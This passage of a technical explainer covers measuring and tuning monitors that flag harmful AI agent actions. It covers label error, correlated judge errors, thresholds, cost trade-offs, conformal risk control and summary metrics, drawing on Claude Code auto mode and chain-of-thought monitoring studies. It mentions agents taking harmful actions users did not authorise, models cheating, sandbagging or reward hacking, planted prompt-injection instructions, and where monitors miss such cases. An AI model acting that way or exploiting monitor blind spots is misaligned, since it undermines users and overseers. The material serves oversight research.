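Labels based on people's decisions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people stop dangerous commands. Claude Code can ask the user to approve each action or, in auto mode, let a classifier decide. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

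The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two stopped, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Every planted command was dangerous by design, so the correct labels were known in advance. If an analyst who didn't know this had used the testers' decisions as labels, the classifier's measured precision on these commands would have been 137 / 937, or 14.6%, even though every block was correct. Its measured TPR would have been 137 / 143, or 96%, higher than the true 89%.

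The study provides little evidence about careful reviewers. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own code, and the prompts interrupted a different task. Someone who receives one flagged action, with time to investigate it and access to the user's original request, might do far better, but the study had no such group. It also didn't measure false positives, because it planted no harmless commands. The company that makes the classifier commissioned the study. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

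Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Labellers working through a long queue of mostly harmless actions may tire in a similar way. Anyone running a labelling team could check for this by planting a few known harmful actions in the queue.

The same post also compares real sessions, where no test design set the correct labels in advance. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, so both percentages depend on that model's judgement.

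### When the labeller shares the monitor's mistakes

The Rogan–Gladen correction can adjust for a labeller that errs often, provided the team measures the labeller's errors on the right cases. A labeller that errs on the same cases as the monitor is more dangerous because its wrong labels make the monitor's errors look correct. If a team labelled the monitor's cases with an exact copy of the monitor, the measured precision and TPR would both be 100%.

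A labeller who shares only some of the monitor's errors can still distort the figures badly. Suppose the labeller recognises all 80 harmful actions that the monitor caught, but also labels 300 of the monitor's 999 wrong flags as harmful and 15 of its 20 misses as harmless. Measured precision is then 380 / 1,079, or 35%, compared with a true precision of 7.4%. Measured TPR is 380 / 385, or 99%, compared with a true TPR of 80%.

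According to Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, label errors that are independent of the monitor's errors usually lower the measured rates, while strongly correlated errors raise them. In one of his simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss scored high on a common summary measure because the labels contained the same mistakes. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a worked example in which a test that detects 80% of infections is measured against a reference test that detects only half of them but never gives a false positive. If the two tests' misses are independent, the measured sensitivity is still 80%. If they have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it rises to 96%, because the two tests tend to detect the same infections.

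Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. A model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't recognise the right answer to a question it would have got wrong. A monitor that is more accurate than its labeller could be underrated in the same way.

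Using a model from another company doesn't solve the problem, because leading models tend to make the same errors whichever company built them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, for 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a wider set of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.07, but the small models were right 66% of the time.

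A panel of similar models therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests. With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) ρ)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' main panel of ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5. The three leading models were worth 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a panel of nine at about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

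It is still uncertain why the labeller's and monitor's errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was, and the correlation between leading models hardly changed. A team can measure the overlap without knowing its cause by having a person label some of the cases on which the labeller and monitor agree.

### Latent-class estimation

Latent-class methods treat the truth about each case as an unknown and estimate every test's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Three monitors on one set of cases are enough in principle, as described earlier. Hui and Walter's design needs only two tests, here a monitor and a labeller, if both judge two groups of cases with different base rates. In each group, the share of cases that both call positive is

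π TPR₁ TPR₂ + (1 − π) FPR₁ FPR₂

and similar formulas give the other combinations. Each group supplies three independent equations, six in all, and there are six unknowns: two base rates, two TPRs and two FPRs.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions: the base rates differ between the two groups, each test has the same error rates in both groups, and the tests' errors are independent given the truth. The second assumption is doubtful for an agent's monitor, whose false positive rate can change with the kind of work the agent does. The third fails whenever some cases are harder than others. A blatant theft of data is easy for both the monitor and the labeller to recognise, a well-disguised one is hard for both, and both may wrongly flag an authorised security test.

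*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* explains that positive correlation generally makes the method overestimate both tests' accuracy. With several tests, the method can instead misjudge the one test that is independent of the others. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 patients who each took four similar blood tests and a bacterial culture. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients but the analysis assumed independence, the 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of simulations. The analysis probably treated infected patients as healthy when all the blood tests missed them, and so counted their correct positive cultures as false positives. Similarly, if four similar language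 models miss the same cases, a human expert who catches them could appear less accurate than they are.

Even so, wrongly assuming independence did less harm than treating the culture as perfect, which lowered the estimated specificity of the blood tests by 10 to 20 percentage points. Models that allow for correlation can do better, but their estimates depend on which correlations the analyst allows. In real data from 320 patients with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection, Keddie and colleagues' estimates of the culture's sensitivity ranged from 60% to 74%.

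The assumption is easier to defend if the tests work in different ways, and *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests* passes on this advice to researchers studying cattle diseases. An agent's actions could be checked with an executable test, the record of what the user authorised and a person's reading of the transcript. These three are more likely to fail on different cases than three language models are.

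### Two labellers, an adjudicator and a small expert sample

Disagreement between labellers is the easiest warning sign to collect. Foody cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in the interpretation of satellite images. Two people should label the same cases without seeing each other's answers or the monitor's verdicts. Suppose they label 200 flags this way:

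| | Second labeller: harmful | Second labeller: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: harmful | 12 | 8 |
| First labeller: harmless | 6 | 174 |

The two labelers agree on 93% of the flags, but they would agree on about 83% by chance because most flags are harmless. Of the 26 flags that at least one of them called harmful, both called only 12 harmful. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.59 for their labels. The annotators of *PreAct-Bench* averaged 0.46.

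A more senior reviewer can then settle the 14 disagreements. Another option is to take the majority of three labels. In Dobi and colleagues' tests, a majority of three human reviews had a sensitivity about 3 percentage points higher than a single review, and an FPR 1.3 to 1.9 points lower. Neither method catches mistakes that the labellers share, so an expert should also read some of the cases they agreed on.

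A small expert sample can correct a large set of cheap labels without relying on error rates from elsewhere. Suppose a language model labels all 1,079 flags and calls 122 of them (11.3%) harmful. An expert reads those 122 and confirms 72, then reads a random 150 of the other 957 and finds one harmful action. That action represents an estimated 957 / 150, or 6.4, harmful actions among the 957, so the estimated precision is (72 + 6.4) / 1,079, or 7.3%. If the expert had found none in the random sample, the estimate would be 6.7%, and with two it would be 7.9%. The estimate can't be negative, and the expert reads only about a quarter of the flags. The method works even if the model's labels contain the same mistakes as the monitor's flags, as long as the expert doesn't make those mistakes too.

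Some cases will stay undecided, and forcing a verdict on them hides the doubt. Suppose the adjudicator of the 14 disagreements finds four harmful and five harmless, and can't settle the other five. Precision is then between 16 / 200 and 21 / 200, or 8.0% to 10.5%. Snowflake's undecided sessions similarly left its detector's precision between 3.4% and 8.0%. Sampling error widens the range in the example to 5.0% to 15.5%, taking the lower end of the Wilson interval for 16 / 200 and the upper end for 21 / 200.

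## How to choose the threshold for raising a flag

An operator can choose a monitor's threshold by using a set of scored, labelled cases to calculate recall and the false positive rate at every possible threshold, then comparing the consequences of the resulting false alarms and misses.

### What changes as the threshold falls

Lowering the threshold adds flags and removes none, so the numbers of true and false positives can only rise or stay the same. The same is true of the TPR and FPR, because their denominators don't depend on the threshold. Precision can rise or fall, because its numerator and denominator can both grow.

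Suppose a monitor has scored ten cases, and the cases with the highest, third-highest and sixth-highest scores are harmful. Lowering the threshold past one case at a time gives:

| Cases flagged | Newest flag | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | harmless | 33% | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | harmful | 67% | 14% | 67% |
| 4 | harmless | 67% | 29% | 50% |
| 5 | harmless | 67% | 43% | 40% |
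| 6 | harmful | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| 10 | four more, all harmless | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold raises precision whenever the new flags contain a larger share of harmful cases than the earlier flags did. Once the monitor flags everything, precision equals the base rate, here 30%. *Information Retrieval on the web and its evaluation* (2012) explains that search researchers often smooth out the ups and downs by reporting, for each level of recall, the highest precision found at that recall or above.

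With many cases, the small jumps mostly disappear, but precision can still rise over a long stretch as the threshold falls if some kind of harmless case gets the highest scores. For example, a monitor might score authorised security tests above most real attacks. Its strictest thresholds would then flag mainly security tests, and precision would improve once the threshold was low enough to include the attacks.

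### ROC and precision-recall curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every threshold. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes a method that sorts the labelled cases from highest score to lowest, then draws the curve in one pass down the list, moving up a step for each positive and right a step for each negative. Cases with the same score have to be counted together, or the curve will depend on their order in the list. This matters for a language model that rates actions from 1 to 10, since thousands of actions will share a rating.

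The curve starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A perfect monitor's curve would reach the top left corner, and flagging at random gives the diagonal.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the TPR. For a fixed set of labelled cases, the precision-recall and ROC curves can each be calculated from the other except where recall is zero, according to *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026). But the precision-recall curve changes with the base rate, so a test set with far more errors than real use will make precision look much too high.

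Suppose the monitor in the running example has three settings, the middle one being the familiar one:

| Setting | TPR | FPR | Correct flags | False alarms | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 1,079 | 7.4% |
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 150 | 33% |

All three settings lie in the leftmost 5% of the ROC plot. The middle and strict settings are separated by less than 1% of its width, although one produces seven times as many flags as the other. This difference is much easier to see on the precision-recall plot.

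A monitor may not be able to reach the points on a straight line between two settings on a precision-recall plot. Halfway between the strict and middle settings, at a TPR of 65%, the line would give a precision of about 20%. But a team that took the strict setting's flags and a random half of the extra flags from the middle setting would have 65 correct flags and about 550 false alarms, a precision of only 10.6%. On an ROC plot, a monitor can reach the points on the line by choosing between the two settings at random, as Provost and Fawcett prove.

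Researchers often summarise a whole curve by the area under it, but an operator needs good results at one threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which agent monitors that ranked cases well did not always produce usable alerts at low false alarm rates.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given its score. If a false alarm costs C_false and a miss costs C_miss, flagging the action costs (1 − p) C_false on average and passing it costs p C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

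(1 − p) C_false < p C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version that also allows for costs when the verdict is right.

Suppose a false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $2,000. The operator should then flag any action with more than a 5 / 2,005 chance of being harmful, or about 0.25%. The three settings compare as follows:

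| Setting | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | $24,975 | $10,000 | $34,975 |
| Middle | $4,995 | $40,000 | $44,995 |
| Strict | $500 | $100,000 | $100,500 |

The loose setting costs the least, although 98% of its flags are wrong. The decision depends on the precision of the *additional* flags. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 4,011 flags, of which 15 (0.37%) are correct. This is just above the 0.25% at which the additional flags break even on cost.

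Few operators know their costs exactly, but a rough estimate may be enough. The loose setting is cheapest if a miss costs more than about 266 false alarms, and the strict setting is cheapest if a miss costs less than about 30. Between those values, the middle setting is cheapest. The best threshold also depends on the base rate. If only 50 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, the loose setting would cost about $30,000 and the middle one about $25,000, so the operator should raise the threshold as the agent improves and harmful actions become rarer.

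An operator can easily count a cost twice. If a harmless action produces $5 of useful work, the operator might record a $5 loss when the monitor blocks it and a $5 gain when the monitor lets it through. That makes a false alarm look like a $10 mistake. Elkan advises measuring every outcome from the same baseline, such as the operator's position before the decision.

The cost rule also works only if the scores are real probabilities. A monitor can rank actions well even if its scores are poor estimates of the probability of harm. In that case, Elkan recommends testing different thresholds on labelled data to find the best one. Scores can also be calibrated for a base rate that differs from the one in real traffic. If a monitor's scores are calibrated on a test set in which half the actions are harmful, adjusting them for traffic with a base rate of 0.1% means dividing the odds by 999. A 0.25%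 chance of harm in that traffic then corresponds to a score of about 0.71. This conversion assumes that the harmful actions in the test set resemble those in real traffic, and that the harmless ones do too.

One threshold may not suit every action. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. By the same reasoning, the threshold for flagging an agent's command should be lower if the command deletes a production database than if it deletes a temporary file.

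### When reviewers are the limit

If the 100,000 actions are one day's traffic and the team can review 1,100 flags a day, the loose setting isn't available, because it produces 5,090. The middle setting, with 1,079, just fits. Provost and Fawcett write this kind of limit as

TPR × positives + FPR × negatives ≤ K

where K is the number of cases the team can handle.

The team could still run the monitor at the loose setting if it reviewed the flags in order of score. The 1,100 highest-scoring flags would include about 80 harmful actions, as many as the middle setting finds. If reviewers instead opened 1,100 of the 5,090 flags at random, they would find only about 21 harmful actions.

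Some monitors have no setting that matches the team's capacity, because their scores take only a few distinct values. A team that could review 2,000 flags might then review all 1,079 from the middle setting and a random 921 of the additional flags raised by the loose setting. It would catch about 83 harmful actions.

A team can also use these costs to decide whether to hire more reviewers. Reviewing all the extra flags from the loose setting would prevent 15 misses, saving $30,000, but it would also mean reviewing 3,996 more false alarms. Hiring is worthwhile if each false alarm costs less than about $7.50, including the cost of hiring.

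### Flags that block, flags for review and flags that only log

The calculations so far assume that every correct flag prevents all of the harm. This is plausible if the monitor blocks the action before it runs. A reviewer who reads the flag an hour later may prevent only part of the harm, and a log entry helps only if someone later investigates.

Suppose a response costs C when the action is harmless and prevents a share s of the harm when it isn't. Its average cost is

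(1 − p) C + p (1 − s) C_miss

and the operator can choose the response with the lowest average cost at each value of p. With a miss still costing $2,000 and some invented figures for the responses, this gives:

| Response | Cost if harmless | Share of harm prevented | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 0% | below 0.01% |
| Log only | $0.01 | 5% | 0.01% to 0.55% |
| Review afterwards | $5 | 50% | 0.55% to 1.5% |
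| Block until a person approves | $20 | 100% | above 1.5% |

A false positive rate (FPR) of 5% may be harmless when a flag is only logged but intolerable when a flag stops the agent. One monitor can therefore have several thresholds, and its FPR should be reported separately for each.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a product that responds to flags in several ways. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. A separate check looks for text that may be an attempt to hijack the agent, such as instructions planted in a web page, and only warns the agent. None of these responses needs a team of reviewers, so review capacity doesn't limit how many flags the system can raise.

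### The two-stage classifier in auto mode

Auto mode's classifier checks actions in two stages, though some actions, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, never reach it. The first stage reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and quickly decides whether to flag each action, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same material but reasons about it before deciding. The system blocks only actions that both stages flag.

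Anthropic reports an FPR and a miss rate for the first stage alone and for the full pipeline. The last two columns here are calculated from them, with an assumed base rate of 0.1%:

| | FPR | Miss rate | TPR / FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 11 | 1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 208 | 17% |

In 100,000 actions, of which 100 were harmful, the first stage would flag about 8,600, including 93 harmful ones. The second stage would clear about 8,100 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, leaving about 480 flags, 83 of them correct. Its slower reasoning is needed for fewer than 9% of the actions that the classifier checks. The second stage can't catch anything the first has passed, so it makes sense to set the first stage loosely.

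The second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile if a miss costs less than about 780 false alarms. If a miss costs $2,000, a false alarm would have to cost more than about $2.57 to justify the second stage. A single false alarm in auto mode may well cost less than that, since the agent usually just tries another approach. But many false alarms in one session cost more than the sum of the retries, because they count toward the limit of 20 blocks. At an FPR of 8.5%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

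The FPR comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, while the miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions. Nine misses would give the reported 17%, with a Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives the first stage's 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.) Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The pipeline missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, which suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of harm.

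The post doesn't explain how Anthropic labelled the 10,000 tool calls. If it counted every block as a false alarm and 0.1% of the calls were harmful, about 8 of the 40 blocks would have been correct. The true FPR would then be closer to 0.3%, and the precision 21% instead of 17%. The assumed base rate affects precision much more. With the reported rates, precision would be 68% at a base rate of 1% and 2% at a base rate of 0.01%.

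In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) might not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

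### Why a tuned threshold tends to exceed its limit

Many operators set a limit on the FPR instead of estimating how bad each kind of error is, then look for the threshold that catches the most harm within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. The simplest way to apply it is to lower the threshold until the FPR on the labelled cases reaches the limit, but the FPR on new cases will then often exceed it.

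Suppose the FPR limit is 5% and the team has labelled 100 harmless actions. It lowers the threshold to the sixth-highest score, so the monitor flags the five actions above it. A new harmless action's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps around the 100 scores, and six of those gaps are above the threshold. The FPR on new actions is therefore 6 / 101 on average, or 5.9%. This exceeds the limit because the team lowered the threshold as far as this particular sample allowed.

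In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 labelled cases split about evenly between positives and negatives. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold with a measured false positive rate (FPR) of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, done by splitting the negatives into five parts and averaging the FPRs, did no better.

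To keep the monitor's true false positive rate (FPR) within the limit, the team allows fewer false alarms in the sample than the limit would permit. If the monitor flags m of the n labelled negatives, the chance that its true FPR exceeds the limit is at most the chance of getting m or fewer flags when each negative has a probability of being flagged equal to the limit. The team picks the largest m for which this chance is acceptably small, say 5%. These negatives must not come from the monitor's training data, because a monitor is often more accurate on cases it was trained on than on new ones.

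Calibrated probabilities don't replace this step because, as *E-valuator* points out, they don't directly determine the false positive rate. For example, flagging only actions with at least a 95% chance of being harmful doesn't set that rate at 5%.

### Conformal risk control

A less strict correction keeps the FPR within the limit on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the loosest threshold for which

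n / (n + 1) × measured FPR + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ limit

This amounts to adding one imaginary negative to the sample, which stands for the next real one, and assuming that the monitor flags it. If the labelled negatives and the next one come from the same source, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so a limit on their average error is also a limit on the expected error for the new case.

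With 100 labelled negatives and a limit of 5%, the methods compare as follows (assuming no tied scores):

| Method | Flags allowed among the 100 | Average FPR on new cases | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 4.95% | 44% |
| Tong and colleagues, 95% confidence | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

Conformal risk control reduces detection only slightly, but an operator who calibrates a monitor once has a 44% chance of getting a threshold that exceeds the limit. The stricter method makes this unlikely but misses more harmful actions.

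Certifying a low limit takes many labelled examples. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to translations of plain language into formal logic, notes that the method can't certify a limit below 1 / (n + 1). A limit of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 labelled negatives. For the stricter method, *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) gives the minimum as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the limit and δ the accepted chance of exceeding it. With a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the minimum is 2,995 labelled negatives. Negatives are plentiful in an agent's traffic, but limiting the miss rate in the same way requires labelled positives, which are much scarcer. A 10% limit on misses with 95% confidence would take at least 29 labelled harmful actions, and with only 29 the monitor would have to catch them all.

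Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested both kinds of correction on language models in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A separate verifier model scored the output at each step, and the monitor raised an alarm when a score first fell below the threshold. Conformal risk control kept false alarms within the limit on average and caught more bad outputs than the stricter correction. On maths problems, it did about as well as *E-valuator*'s more complicated method and usually raised the alarm earlier.

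*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a newsletter article about the paper, gives detection rates at a false alarm limit of 20%. The monitor caught about 80% of the wrong solutions by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model, and about 75% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. But Mistral got 74% of the problems wrong and Haiku only 10%, so if the false alarm rate was 20% for both, about 92% of the alarms were right for Mistral and only 29% for Haiku.

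A calibrated threshold can't make up for poor scores. According to the newsletter, the monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on a dataset for which the verifier had been specially trained. With a general-purpose verifier, it caught only 32% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, compared with 54% for *E-valuator*. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths verifier with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation, detection fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm limit of about 30%.

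Conformal risk control can limit the FPR or the miss rate because each moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Precision can move in either direction, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a measure can do this, the error can exceed its limit by almost any amount. One fix is to replace each case's error at a given threshold with the worst error at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the method far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a less drastic fix that applies the same idea to the average error, but its guarantee holds only as the sample becomes very large.

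An operator who wants a certain precision can instead convert it into a limit on the FPR, using the formula from the section on base rates. At a base rate of 0.1%, a precision of 50% with a TPR of 50% requires an FPR of about 0.05%. Conformal risk control would need at least 1,999 labelled negatives to certify that limit. The operator would also have to recalculate the limit whenever the base rate changed.

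## Single-number summaries for comparing monitors

Describing a monitor at one threshold takes at least two numbers, such as the TPR and the FPR. People who compare many monitors usually want one number for each, so they combine the rates or summarise the whole curve. The common summaries can rank the same monitors in opposite orders, because they weigh misses against false alarms differently.

### Five summaries at one threshold

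Several summaries use the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of negatives that the monitor passes, or 1 minus the FPR. The monitor in the running example has a TNR of 99%. The last column of the table below shows the results for this monitor if half of all actions were harmful and its TPR and FPR stayed the same.

| Summary | Formula | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.990 | 0.895 |
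| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Product | TPR × TNR | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| F1 | 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN) | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is high at a base rate of 0.1% because 98,901 of the 100,000 actions are true negatives. Balanced accuracy and the product don't change with the base rate, since the TPR depends only on the positives and the TNR only on the negatives.

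F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, and it doesn't use the number of true negatives. The harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the smaller number, so a precision of 7.4% and a TPR of 80% give an F1 of 0.14.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and labels, with each coded as 0 or 1. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and about 0 for random flagging. When positives are rare, it nearly equals √(precision × TPR), which here is √(0.074 × 0.8), or 0.24. Like F1, this is an average of precision and TPR, but a low precision reduces it less. M. H. Doolittle used the square of this correlation to rate Finley's tornado forecasts in the 1880s, before the measure was named after Matthews. The correlation was 0.38 for Finley and would have been 0 for someone who never forecast a tornado.

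A low Matthews correlation is normal when errors are rare. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) finds that Matthews correlations cluster between −0.1 and 0.1 on heavily imbalanced data, even when accuracy is high. The monitor in the running example would have to cut its FPR from 1% to 0.02% to reach a correlation of 0.8 at a base rate of 0.1%.

### Each summary implies a price for a miss

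The previous section compared three settings of one monitor. The five summaries disagree about which is best:

| Summary | Loose (TPR 95%, FPR 5%) | Middle (80%, 1%) | Strict (50%, 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.9985 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.895 | 0.75 |
| TPR × TNR | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. Balanced accuracy weights a miss more heavily than a false alarm by the ratio of negatives to positives. With 100 harmful actions and 99,900 harmless ones, one miss lowers the score as much as 999 false alarms. This weight changes with the base rate and doesn't depend on how much damage each error causes.

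F1 does not weigh false alarms against missed errors at a fixed rate. Lowering the threshold raises F1 only if the precision of the additional flags is more than half the current F1. Going from the strict setting to the middle one adds about 929 flags, of which 30 (3.2%) are correct. That is far below 20%, half the strict setting's F1 of 0.40, so F1 falls. But at the costs in the earlier example, flags are worth adding as long as more than 0.25% of them are correct.

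None of the five summaries ranks the middle setting first, although it is the best choice whenever a miss is between about 30 and 266 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who knows even roughly how much worse a miss is should instead compare the total harm from misses and false alarms at each setting.

### F1 and the product TPR × TNR

Researchers who study chain-of-thought monitoring often want to know whether one model's misconduct is easier to detect than another's. To measure this, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI multiply recall by one minus the false positive rate. They call the product "g-mean²" because its square root is the g-mean.

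In *CoT monitorability*, the blogger yongzx explains that F1 would be a poor choice because it depends on how often a model cheats. Suppose a monitor has a TPR and a TNR of 99% on each of several models that cheat at different rates. The product of TPR and TNR is 0.98 for all of them, but F1 is 0.99 for a model that cheats 90% of the time, 0.91 for one that cheats 5% of the time and 0.66 for one that cheats 1% of the time. (The post gives 0.33 for the last, an arithmetic error.) Someone comparing F1 scores would wrongly conclude that the model that cheats least is the hardest to monitor.

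F1 can also be high for a useless monitor if most cases are positive. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the base rate. In Naagarajan and Streif's test of failure detection, where 90% of runs were failures, that F1 would be 0.95. The product would be zero, because a monitor that flags everything has a TNR of zero.

For predicting reviewers' workload, however, the product's insensitivity to the base rate is a fault. Cutting the running monitor's FPR from 1% to 0.1% would raise its precision from 7.4% to 44%, but the product would only go from 0.79 to 0.80. The product also can't distinguish a monitor with a TPR of 64% and a TNR of 100% from one with 80% for both. On the 100,000 actions, they would do this:

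| TPR and TNR | Product | Harmful actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% and 100% | 0.64 | 64 | 0 |
| 80% and 80% | 0.64 | 80 | 19,980 |

yongzx mentions this pair as a limitation and worries about the 36% of misconduct that the monitor without false alarms misses. With so few harmful actions, the other monitor's false alarms look like the bigger problem, but either could be unacceptable, and the product shows neither.

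Random flagging doesn't have a fixed score either. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, while one that catches 16% of the positives with no false alarms scores only 0.16.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, report scores in this range. They slipped irrelevant details into prompts, such as a remark about an airline's labour practices in a request for help choosing a flight, and asked a monitor to tell from the model's reasoning whether the detail had affected its answer. The scores varied greatly between the four kinds of task:

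| Task | Share of changed answers detected | TPR × TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 16% | 0.16 |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 0.49 |
| Multiple-choice questions with a pattern in the example answers | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | 0.18 |
| Choice of software library | 93% | 0.81 |

Guan and colleagues' own evaluations give roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall. Fu and colleagues showed that the TPR in the product is only an upper limit in tests of this kind. The detection rates are easier to interpret than the products, because a low product could come from misses, false alarms or both. When Betley and colleagues split their product scores into the component rates, the TNRs were at or near 1 for every model, so almost all the differences came from the TPR.

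Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, use the product to compare monitors rather than the models being monitored. Their monitor is a small language model that checks another model's reasoning for a behaviour described to it. Averaged over 11 kinds of behaviour, it scored 69.6 out of 100 with specific descriptions and 66.8 with general ones. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-Flash, scored 68.3 and 55.1 respectively.

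These averages hide large differences. With specific descriptions, OwlSight scored 96.8 on sandbagging but 18.0 on reward hacking, where a model games the measure of its success. A rival monitor scored 43.9 on reward hacking. Several rivals scored zero on some behaviours, which means they either missed every positive or flagged every negative, but the score doesn't show which. Each monitor also had to use one threshold for all 11 behaviours, so some low scores may come from a badly placed threshold rather than poor detection.

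### The areas under the two curves

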